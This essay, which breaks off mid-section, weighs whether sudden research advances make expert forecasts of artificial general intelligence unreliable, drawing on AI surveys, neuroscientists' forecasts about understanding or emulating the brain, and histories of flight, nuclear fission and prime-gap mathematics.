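# Sudden advances in research and the reliability of expert forecasts of general intelligence

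## The claim, its terms and the state of AI in late 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Since at least 2009, researchers have surveyed AI experts on when it will arrive. Other forecasters use prediction markets, where the price of a bet serves as a probability, or models that extrapolate the computing power companies use to train AI systems. Forecasts differ by decades. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, expert forecasts shifted from mid-century towards the near term within five years, and the central estimates from markets and computing-based models are now in the 2030s.

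A common objection to all such dates is that research on intelligence does not move at a pace anyone can extrapolate. The neuroscience entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins made it in a 2019 interview, after recalling that neuroscientists had guessed anything from 50 years to never for understanding the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Hawkins argued that progress of this kind is a "step function" and that nobody can say when the step will come. The objection joins two claims:

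- (a) research on intelligence advances by step changes, meaning large advances in a short time after a long period of little visible progress;
- (b) expert dates for AGI therefore carry little information.

Both could be true. But (b) does not follow from (a), and a person could quite reasonably accept either one and reject the other.

### Why sudden progress need not make dates useless

Many sudden events are easy to predict. Water in a kettle starts to boil suddenly, but anyone with a thermometer can say roughly when it will. Other sudden events can't be predicted individually but have known odds. No physicist can say when a particular atom of radium-226 will decay, but about half the atoms in any sample decay within 1,600 years. A forecaster who gave an atom a 50% chance of decaying in that time would be making an excellent forecast, even though the decay has no warning signs.

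The argument that sudden advances make forecast dates useless therefore needs further premises. One is that AGI depends on a breakthrough nobody has yet made. If today's methods can reach AGI with more computing power and engineering, the uneven history of earlier research doesn't matter. The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods would be enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. The sample is small, but opinion is divided enough that the premise can't be taken for granted.

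The step must also come without warning. Forecasters can date even an abrupt event if they have a leading indicator, something measurable that changes before the event happens, as water temperature does before boiling. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) looked for abrupt jumps in AI's ability to do work tasks. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. The researchers found little evidence of sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks. Most of the improvement was steady and broad. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Forecasters can extrapolate such a trend, and the researchers project success rates of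 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030. But the data cover little more than a year, all of it within the era of large language models (systems that learn by predicting text), and they measure how useful the systems are to workers. That usefulness could grow smoothly even if the underlying research advances came suddenly.

An expert who cannot name the year of a breakthrough may still know that the chance per year is nearer 5% than 0.5%, which is a lot to know. Many researchers evidently think they know this sort of thing. In the Cybernews poll, 66% said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, and 52.4% said it needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 19 of the 103 respondents must have held both views. Unless they think the breakthrough has already happened, those respondents were putting a date on one, which Hawkins says nobody can do. Whether such dates are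 reliable has to be settled by evidence.

Conversely, showing that survey dates are unreliable would not show that progress comes in steps. Expert dates could be worthless even in a field that advanced perfectly smoothly, if the experts answered carelessly or had no practice at forecasting. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) warn in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the researchers they surveyed are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it.

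### What the dates are dates of

Grace and colleagues, who ran what they believe was the largest survey of AI researchers to that point, asked about two milestones they defined themselves. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The milestones look almost identical, since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. The 2026 review of AGI forecasting mistakenly describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which respondents were told to disregard.

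*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a different definition, used by the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Software could meet this definition and still fall well short of HLMI, which also covers physical work such as surgery and house wiring and must cost less than human workers.

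### Timelines and medians

A timeline is a person's or a model's estimate of when AGI will arrive. The useful kind gives a probability for each year, because a bare date hides how sure the forecaster is. In April and May 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100 and, supposing that it will, a 25% chance of its arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The Institute's summary leads with 2050. But the 20% chance that AGI does not come this century has to count as well. By 2050 the overall probability is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and by 2065 it is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, so even odds fall somewhere between those years. (The figures are medians of separate answers, so the multiplication only approximates what any one panelist believes.)

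"Median" has two uses here. A person's median is the year by which that person thinks AGI is as likely as not. A group's median forecast is the middle answer when its members' answers are put in order. Grace and colleagues report a slightly different figure. They ask each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fit a gamma distribution (a smooth curve often used for waiting times) to the three points, average everybody's curves and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

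Suppose five hypothetical experts name the year by which they give AGI even odds, and they answer 2031, 2036, 2050, 2090 and never. The median is 2050. A second panel that answers 2048, 2049, 2050, 2051 and 2052 has the same median, but it would be a mistake for a government to plan for both in the same way, because two members of the first panel give AGI at least even odds by 2036. The median can also be a poor guide to how opinion has changed. If the middle expert on the first panel moves from 2050 to 2070, the median moves by twenty years, although the other four experts have not changed their answers. If the expert who said 2090 switches to 2300, the median stays the same.

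Averaging the same five people's curves gives a different answer. Suppose they put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 90%, 80%, 50%, 10% and 0%. The average is 46%, so the averaged curve reaches 50% after 2050.

### Four ways a forecast can be unreliable

People who call AGI forecasts unreliable may have any of four complaints in mind.

*Spread* is disagreement among experts. IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner* (2017) collects predictions of when computers will be as capable as the brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected it by 2029. The psychologist Gary Marcus thought fluent reading and reasoning could still take machines 20 to 50 years. The economist Robin Hanson estimated about a century if engineers manage to emulate brains in software, and two to four centuries if they do not. Experts also disagree on narrower questions, such as whether AI will solve, or substantially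 help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the top quarter of experts put the chance at 81% and the bottom quarter at 30% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

A *wording effect* is a change in the answer caused by a change in the question. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, another of the magazine's contributors, changed the question to ask about machines recognisably as intelligent and as conscious as humans, and then said well over 100 years. Part of the gap between his forecast and Kurzweil's therefore arises because they answered different questions. Among AI researchers, the effect is larger than most people would guess from the definitions. In the December 2024 survey round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 50% year was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for the automation of every occupation.

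*Drift* is movement in the answers from one survey to the next. The AI researchers' 50% year for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2042 in the December 2024 round. Individual forecasters' dates also drift. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029, meaning a system so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. By 10 November he and his co-authors on Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) all thought it likely to arrive during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Drift is not a fault in itself, since forecasters should change their dates when they get new information. But that information should sometimes move the dates later as well as earlier. If a group's dates move earlier in every survey, anyone, including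 the group itself, could have improved each forecast by choosing an earlier date.

*Error* means that the forecast turns out wrong. It is hard to establish for AGI because most of the forecast dates lie in the future, so the evidence has to come from forecasts of nearer events. One example is the time horizon measured by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the longest software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long the horizon at 80% success would be by the end of the year. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos, about eighteen minutes short of the median forecast for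 the end of the year.

### What AI systems could do in late 2026

Readers who last looked closely at AI in 2023 or 2024 will misjudge most of the forecasts that follow. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gathers its scores. Astra got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the operation of an ordinary computer. ARC-AGI-3 places a system in unfamiliar interactive environments, where it must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, measured 62.7% for Astra with its standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It scored lower on some other tests, including Terminal-Bench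 4.0 (57.9%) and AutomationBench (41.4%). OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, a more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when AGI Society published its comparison on 10 September. If it stands, the event to which the bottom quarter of the panel gave a 30% chance by 2040 has already happened. AI also speeds up its own development. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. By December the benchmark scores were three months old, which is long enough in this field for them to understate the newest systems'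 abilities.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

Some people say that AGI has already arrived. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that "we're into the AGI era now" and that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in the same month that AGI had arrived. AGI Society notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) reports that Huang had offered a modest definition earlier in the year, an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

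Researchers with no model to sell also disagree, as do some inside the large companies. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, spoke to several. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI research, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet before it could reason. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer of the field, uses Astra and values its speed but finds no creative spark in it. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, applies a graded scheme that rated the systems of 2025 as "emerging" AGI, one grade below "competent". In the Cybernews poll, 23 of the 103 researchers said AGI already exists.

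The choice of definition can decide whether an old forecast counts as accurate. By Agüera y Arcas's standard, Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 was several years too late, and the 2016 forecast by AI researchers, which gave even odds by 2061, was about four decades too late. But those researchers were asked about HLMI, and their forecast has not yet been refuted on that definition, because machines in 2026 do not, for example, wire houses better and more cheaply than electricians.

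Forecasters have tried two ways around the lack of an accepted test for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute asks when more than half of its panel will agree that AGI exists. That forecast can be checked, but it answers a question about expert opinion rather than about machines. Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage instead listed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Most of the contributors to IEEE Spectrum in 2017 did neither, so nobody can score their dates without first deciding what they meant. Brooks did say what his date referred to, but his version of the question includes consciousness, which also has no accepted test.

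## Surveys of neuroscientists: how long until the brain is understood

Hawkins told his story on a podcast, after the host, Lex Fridman, asked how far people were from "solving intelligence". Hawkins had once run the Redwood Neuroscience Institute, which held symposia for about 35 scientists at a time from around the world. He asked all of them how long it would take to understand how the neocortex works, and they answered in turn. The typical answer was 50 to 100 years, but some people said 500 years and some said never.

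This poll is weak evidence. Hawkins published no figures from it, and he was probably recalling answers more than ten years old, since he founded the institute in 2002 and his company, Numenta, in 2005, according to Fridman in *Jeff Hawkins*. The scientists answered aloud and in turn, so those who spoke late had already heard what numbers their colleagues thought respectable. Hawkins doesn't seem to have told them what would count as understanding. He was also telling the story to show that his colleagues were too gloomy, which gave him a reason to emphasize estimates like 500 years over ones like 30.

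Even if the account is accurate, answers of 50 to 100 years, given in about 2003, refer to dates between 2053 and 2103. Those dates have not passed, so the poll is evidence that the experts disagreed but not that they were wrong. Hawkins thought they were wrong because he believed his own team had already made much of the discovery.

### Hawkins's own dates

Immediately after saying that nobody can predict a step function, Hawkins said he felt that he had "already passed" a step. He put the remaining time at under 20 years if, over the next five, he could persuade other people, including machine learning researchers, that his ideas were right. If he failed, or if the ideas were wrong, he didn't know how long it would take, "but it's not 50 years". He compared the process to the spread of electric cars, which he guessed would take about 20 years.

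The step was presumably the Thousand Brains Theory, which Numenta put forward in 2017. The theory holds that the neocortex builds many models of the world rather than one. It consists of many copies of a small unit, the cortical column, and each column learns its own models of whole objects as the senses move over them. The columns then vote on what the object is.

Hawkins's position is more consistent than it sounds, because a discovery may be impossible to date in advance and still take a fairly regular time to spread once made. But the forecast then depends on recognising that the discovery has happened, and his record on this is not reassuring. Jurvetson's *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* reproduces a trade-press report of a 2014 conference at which Hawkins said of reverse engineering the cortex, "We're going to finish this off in less than five years, I believe." He also called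 progress "incremental but also exponential", which describes a trend that people can extrapolate and is hard to reconcile with the step functions of 2019.

The deadline Hawkins set in 2014 fell in 2019, the year of the podcast. As a forecast of what neuroscience would know by then, it failed, and he was still hoping to get other people to read the papers. On a generous reading he met the deadline, since he had a theory that satisfied him.

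The five years he gave himself for persuasion ended in 2024. In January 2025 Numenta split in two when its Thousand Brains Project became an independent non-profit. The project explained that Numenta had always had two missions, to reverse-engineer the neocortex and to apply what it learned to AI. The non-profit would build a new kind of AI that learns through movement and sensation, while Numenta would work on improving deep learning, the mainstream method of training large artificial neural networks. Numenta had set out to replace mainstream AI with something closer to the brain, but that month it described its business as technology that speeds up transformer models such as GPT and cuts the power they use.

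The non-profit started with an executive director, Viviane Clay, and seven full-time employees, according to The NonProfit Times' *NPO Launched For Neuroscience Sensorimotor*. Hawkins stayed on as research adviser and board member. His goals for it in 2026, set out in the Thousand Brains Project's *2025/12* (2025), were to expand the community of contributors, build a software platform and add capabilities. The Thousand Brains Project's *2026/04* (2026) reports a working prototype in a physics simulator and progress on modelling objects made of other objects. The team is small and its research is at an early stage, but it may yet succeed. Hawkins's forecast of "under 20 years" runs until 2039, but it depended on machine learning researchers taking up the ideas, and for the most part they have not. If they didn't, he said he didn't know how long it would take, except that it wouldn't take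 50 years, and nobody can show that to be wrong before 2069.

### The survey of 312 neuroscientists

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, report a more careful poll, though on a different question. They surveyed neuroscientists between August and October 2024 on how the brain stores long-term memories. Near the end of the survey, they asked when someone would first make a whole brain emulation of a worm (*C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons), a mouse and a human. They defined an emulation as a digital version that copies the brain's internal workings so closely that nobody could tell its behaviour from the original's.

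The researchers recruited two groups. The first was 305 specialists in the engram, the physical trace that a memory leaves in the brain. The researchers found them by searching the medical literature and the author list of a book on the subject, and offered each $75. The second was 4,125 people whose email addresses appeared in the abstract booklets of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, from 2022 to 2024. Most of this group were offered $20 from the start. The other tenth were initially offered nothing, but so few replied that the researchers decided to pay them too.

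Excluding dead addresses, 33 engram specialists (12.1%) and 279 conference attendees (7.3%) replied. Only 230 of the 312 finished the survey, and the emulation questions came in the fifth of six sections, so the date estimates probably rest on closer to 230 responses. The researchers argue that the low response rates did limited harm because the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so people could not have declined out of dislike for questions they had not seen. That is a fair point, but people who answer surveys for a $20 gift card may differ in other ways from those who delete the email.

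Two of the three authors have a visible interest in the subject. Emil Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, which promotes preserving people after death in the hope of reviving them, and Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book arguing that we should abolish death. If this affected the survey, it would probably make emulation look near, but respondents put human emulation far off.

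| Species | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Each figure is the median of the respondents' answers. Respondents had to choose from a fixed list of years, which ran by decades from 2025 to 2095 and then went to 2125, 2150 and 2200, or answer "Never". Anyone whose real answer for humans lay between about 2110 and 2137 would have chosen 2125, so the headline year is accurate to a decade or two at best. The last column for humans is less precise still, because someone whose answer for 90% confidence was 2400 had to choose between 2200 and "Never".

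This format is nevertheless much better than asking each scientist in a room for a single number, as happened at Redwood, because respondents could say how sure they were. The interval between their 10% and 90% estimates widens from 20 years for the worm to 125 for the human. The median respondent, who gives even odds by 2125, also gives a 10% chance within about 50 years. Hawkins might well have found that forecast less gloomy than a single number from the same person.

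Answers to the other questions suggest why the dates vary. Neuroscientists still disagree about how memory works. Although 70.5% agreed that the brain holds long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons, they did not agree on how fine a level of detail matters. Asked how likely it was that a perfectly preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories, they gave a median of 41%, with one cluster of answers near 75% and another near 10%. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare the situation with genetics, where biologists know that three letters of DNA specify one building block of a protein. Neuroscientists have not agreed on any equivalent for memory. It is not surprising that they can't say when somebody will copy a brain if they don't know what the copy has to include.

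Self-rated expertise in memory had almost no correlation with estimates about preserved brains. The engram specialists gave a lower median than the conference attendees, 30% against 50%, but there were so few specialists that the gap could easily be chance. The strongest correlation in the data (0.76, where 1 is a perfect match) was between people's own estimates and their guesses at what colleagues would say, so people tended to assume that the field agreed with them. Some were more modest, and one described an answer in the comments as "wild speculation".

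### What would count as understanding

Engineers might copy a brain neuron by neuron and run the copy without knowing why it works. They might also understand the principles of the neocortex long before they could copy one. The 2125 estimate for emulation therefore doesn't correct the Redwood answers about understanding, even though both put success several generations away.

*Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025), from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, comes closer to Hawkins's question. The Centre asked 12 researchers whether we will ever truly understand the brain, how we would know, and how long it might take. None gave a number of years. The Centre filed three answers under "Never", two under "Not in our lifetime", two under "It depends on the definition of understanding", three under "Is it even possible?" and two under "Eventually!" Ehud Ahissar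 of the Weizmann Institute, whose answer was filed under "Eventually!", began by saying that it would take forever.

Most of the neuroscientists were answering a very demanding version of the question. Botond Roska, who works on vision in Basel, said that even if researchers explained every circuit neuron by neuron, they would then have to study each cell, each gene and each protein. Peter Dayan of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics put the chance of a complete understanding at essentially zero. But he pointed out that physicists have not finished with particle physics either, and said he would settle for a coarse model good enough to predict behaviour and guide psychiatric treatment. Arjun Bharioke, also in Basel, would be happy to look at a group of neurons and their connections and correctly predict what one of the neurons will do.

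Hawkins wanted something closer to Dayan's coarse model, a handful of principles that the neocortex uses everywhere. A neuroscientist who says we will "never" understand every protein could still agree that somebody will find such principles by 2050. Some of the gap between Hawkins and the people in the room at Redwood therefore probably came from how the question was worded. It is impossible to say how much, because nobody asked them both questions.

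The 12 answers also bear on whether neuroscience advances in sudden jumps. Martin Munz in Basel described rare moments when an experiment makes something clear and "all of a sudden you've jumped ahead". Munz said the scientist then sees 50 more questions. Roska called the whole enterprise "a slow progression". Both descriptions can be true, since a field in which individual scientists have sudden insights every week will still seem to progress smoothly overall. Hawkins's argument depends on a single insight big enough to advance the whole field, which is far rarer.

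Dileep George, who works on brain-inspired AI at DeepMind, said dates are also hard to set because the obstacles are partly social. Somebody has to bring together a team with the right outlook and keep it on the problem for years, while the AI boom offers its members quicker rewards for building products. Even a forecaster who knew all the science could get the date wrong if the best researchers left to found start-ups.

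### A simulated human brain by 2019

Few forecasts in this field name a date that has already passed, but one from July 2009 does. The neuroscientist Henry Markram directed the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which had simulated parts of a rat brain. He told the TED Global conference in Oxford that it was possible to build a human brain and "we can do it in 10 years". Fildes reported the speech for BBC News in *Artificial brain ’10 years away’*.

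The promised hologram did not give a talk in 2019. National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* notes that Markram had been claiming for years that he could simulate a human brain within a decade. The date kept moving back, which should have worried people, but in January 2013 the European Commission awarded his Human Brain Project a billion euros. Many neuroscientists objected to the idea and to its cost. *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) describes the open letters against the project that followed, Markram's loss of the leadership in 2015, and a partial shift towards software and data infrastructure. Reviewers of a recent paper from the collaboration found its results solid but thought that a much smaller part of the model could have produced them.

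Mineault, a neuroscientist who writes about AI, blames both the project's overpromising and its method. A detailed simulation needs measurements of what goes on inside neurons, and in many cases the instruments to make them did not yet exist. The project never planned to take the measurements itself. Measurement has improved since then. In 2024 a model of a whole fruit fly brain, reconstructed from electron microscope images, reproduced part of the fly's natural feeding behaviour. That was an impressive result, though for a fly's brain rather than a human's.

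Specialists disagreed at the time about how close they were to simulating a brain. In November 2009 Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced that a program had simulated a cat's brain, and the work won a major computing prize. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* recounts that Markram, who had recently promised to simulate a human brain, accused Modha of "mass deception".

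Markram's forecast was too optimistic, and so was Hawkins's in 2014. Both men were leading projects that needed supporters, which gave them a motive to name an early date and to believe it. Two cases don't establish a rule, but the forecasts about understanding or copying the brain that have come due were too early, while those of the pessimists at Redwood have not yet been proven wrong.

Neuroscientists have done better at forecasting the results of planned projects. Mineault went back to a 2014 book of essays in which the Allen Institute in Seattle laid out plans to catalogue the brain's cell types, map its connections and record its responses. The institute delivered the datasets and put them online. The book's afterword by Christof Koch and Gary Marcus, written as a visit from a time traveller, has the public turning against large brain simulations in the 2020s, but the backlash came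 years earlier. Mineault concludes that a detailed plan with a budget and an organisation behind it will generally reach its goals. That seems right, but it depends on knowing what has to be done and how to do it, as the Allen Institute did. Nobody knows this about finding out how the neocortex works, so nobody can write a budget for it.

Entrepreneurs still make ten-year forecasts. РБК-Украина's *ChatGPT может стать устаревшим*, drawing on a Wired story, describes Flourish, a start-up backed by Jeff Bezos and valued at $2.5 billion. Its staff study cortical columns, as Hawkins does, and expect to produce a full analogue of the human brain in 7 to 10 years.

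### From understanding brains to building machines

These dates are for understanding the brain, so a forecaster can turn them into AGI timelines only by assuming that nobody can build an intelligent machine without that understanding. Hawkins did assume this, saying in the 2019 interview that researchers would be "wasting time" until they had a theory of what the brain does. He complained that mainstream researchers cared only about doing 0.1% better on the next benchmark, and that their networks learned in one phase and worked in another, while a brain does both at once. If he was right that a theory must come first, the typical Redwood answer would put AGI no earlier than the 2050s.

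The success of systems whose designers had no such theory is strong evidence against this. Transformers, the 2017 network design that most language models use, write software and solve research-level mathematics problems. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes how they differ from brains. They lack the loops by which brain activity feeds back on itself. They have no working memory of their own, and instead reread an ever longer input at each step. They have no sense of time, so ChatGPT cannot wait ten seconds before answering unless it runs a separate program. Their central operation multiplies one set of activity levels by another, which real neurons could do only awkwardly. The science historian Matthew Cobb says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that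 at all".

AI took from neuroscience the idea that a network stores information in the strength of its connections, as well as the inspiration for several standard techniques. But engineers borrowed these ideas piecemeal, without waiting for anyone to explain the neocortex. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022) made a milder case than Hawkins's, though Hawkins was one of its 27 authors. It proposed investing in research that joins the two fields to accelerate progress in AI. If brain research only speeds AI up, slow progress in neuroscience would delay AGI somewhat but would not set an earliest date for it.

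Hawkins replies that these systems are not intelligent in the sense he cares about. He has called ChatGPT one of the "more limited forms of AI", in an interview found by a contributor to the forum thread *Seeking a Jeff Hawkins quote*. In 2019 he told Fridman that human-level intelligence was a "false goal". A tiny one-chip computer is a computer because it works on the same principles as a large one, and he thinks a machine should likewise count as intelligent, at any scale, if it works on the right principles. This view is coherent, but it means that no performance could show that a transformer was intelligent, and that his "under 20 years" was never a forecast of AGI as people usually define it. The forum post *Jeff Hawkins on neuromorphic AGI within 20 years* mistook it for one, which was easy to do.

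A better defence of the premise is that brains do some things that current machines do badly. Flourish's founders complain that today's models stop learning once training ends and need vastly more text than a child hears. In 2025 George said that AI systems were far from human flexibility, common sense and economy with data. Part of that is already out of date, because a year later GPT-6 Astra was more economical with its actions than the median human on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3, though that result doesn't address how much data its training took. If AGI turns out to need brain-like learning, and engineers find no substitute, neuroscience could matter a great deal again. Sussillo (2026), in *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?*, discusses where the two fields might still meet, and the interview's caption suggests that neuroscience may yet "unveil secrets for AI" in the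 long term.

A working emulation of a human brain that ran at a reasonable speed could do human intellectual work, so it would itself be a form of AGI. AGI could also arrive sooner by another route. The chance of AGI by any given year must therefore be at least as high as the chance of a human emulation by that year, which the median neuroscientist puts at 10% by 2075 and 50% by 2125. The Forecasting Research Institute's AI experts put the chance of AGI at roughly 60% by 2065, well above that minimum, so the two groups do not contradict each other.

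The two forecasts are an odd combination, though. Someone who expected AGI by mid-century would presumably expect it to help with brain research, and would have to explain why emulating a human brain should take another 75 years. The neuroscientists who chose 2125 may not have expected AGI so soon, or may not have thought about it while answering a questionnaire on memory. The Transmitter's essay suggests that AI may now have more to offer neuroscience than neuroscience has to offer AI. It also gives a reason to doubt that this help will settle the matter quickly. OpenAI's engineers can look up the strength of every connection in ChatGPT, which no neuroscientist can do for a mouse, but they still don't deeply understand how it works.

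## Case histories of stalled research that suddenly advanced

Hawkins's argument assumes that research advances very little for a long time, then a great deal at once. Some problems do have that history. It is harder to establish whether anyone could have predicted when the advance would come, because the people who tell these stories know how they ended and remember the most foolish predictions best. For each case, it helps to know how long the field had been stuck, what experts were saying shortly before the advance, what had been missing, and whether an attentive outsider could have seen the advance coming.

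### Powered flight

The English baronet George Cayley worked out the layout of the modern aeroplane in 1799, with fixed wings for lift and a separate device for propulsion. A century later nobody had flown one under power. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides, steering by swinging his body, before a crash killed him in 1896.

In the summer of 1901 the Wright brothers' new glider produced about a third of the lift they had calculated, and they went home to Ohio discouraged. In November 1908 Wilbur Wright told the Aéro-Club de France that in 1901 he had said to his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. He was recalling, seven years later, something he had said in low spirits, though people often quote it as an expert forecast. Versions of the remark also differ. Wilbur elsewhere remembered saying that flight would not come in their lifetimes, and Fred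 Kelly's 1943 biography of the brothers gives the figure as a thousand years.

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, built an aeroplane with US War Department money, and on 7 October 1903 it fell into the Potomac River on launch. Two days later an editorial writer at the New York Times guessed that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working flying machine in one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew 69 days later, on 17 December. The newspaper's figure was presumably a joke at Langley's expense, but the astronomer Simon Newcomb was serious when he suggested later that October that people might never solve the problem of flight.

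The Wrights' advances since 1901 were mostly in measurement and control. They built a small wind tunnel, tested up to 200 model wings and found that the standard figure engineers used for air pressure was much too high. In 1902 they linked a movable rudder to the cables that twisted the wings, which let the pilot turn without slipping sideways, and they made hundreds of glides. By then Wilbur was no longer pessimistic. The brothers applied for a patent in March 1903, nine months before their first powered flight.

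The editorial writer was watching Langley, who had the money and the reputation, but an outsider could have known about the Wrights' 1902 glides. Octave Chanute, a retired engineer who corresponded with most of the serious experimenters, told French aviators about them in April 1903, and Wilbur described them to the Western Society of Engineers in Chicago that June.

### The nuclear chain reaction

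Physicists had known since about 1903 that atoms held enormous amounts of energy, but thirty years later they still had no practical way to release it. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". That was a fair description of the methods of the day, because nearly all the particles that physicists fired at a target missed. Privately, he advised Maurice Hankey, a senior British defence official, to keep an eye on the subject.

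The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in London and, by his own account, thought of a better method while crossing a street. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, each of those could set off another atom, and the reaction would sustain itself. If *k* is the average number of neutrons from one event that go on to cause another, one neutron becomes *k* to the power *n* neutrons after *n* rounds. The reaction dies out when *k* is 0.99, but when *k* is 1.01 it grows a thousandfold in about 700 rounds, which takes a tiny fraction of a second in a lump of metal.

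Leo Szilard didn't know which element could sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and he spent years on the wrong candidates. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his secret patent, that maintaining it no longer seemed necessary. In Berlin that same week, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were finishing a paper reporting that uranium bombarded with neutrons yielded barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out over Christmas that the uranium nucleus had split. In January Szilard cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

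Leo Szilard recalled that early in 1939 Enrico Fermi, then at Columbia University, called a chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility and, when pressed, put the chance at ten per cent. In Szilard's account, the physicist Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. By March, groups in New York and Paris had detected the neutrons released by fission, which a chain reaction needs.

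From then on, the people closest to the work could see the result coming. Fermi's team built test piles of uranium and graphite and used them to estimate *k* for a pile of unlimited size. The figure was 0.87 in 1941 and passed 1 in the summer of 1942, once manufacturers supplied purer materials. Fermi calculated how many layers the full pile in Chicago would need, and it sustained a reaction on 2 December 1942 with about that many in place. Outsiders could also follow the research until 1940. Physicists published about a hundred papers on fission in the year after its discovery, but then the American and British ones stopped publishing. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the papers had stopped, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin in 1942.

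### Gaps between prime numbers

Mathematicians have long suspected that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. For most of the twentieth century they could not even prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other, however large that distance.

In 2005 Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım came very close to proving that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. The average gap between primes around a number *N* is about the natural logarithm of *N*, and they proved that for any fraction of this average, however small, infinitely many gaps are smaller. They also connected the problem to the remainders left when primes are divided by a number *q*. Each possible remainder occurs about equally often, and existing theorems guaranteed this, on average, for *q* up to about the square root of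 *N*, or *N* to the power ½. They showed that raising this exponent above ½ by any amount would be enough to prove the fixed bound.

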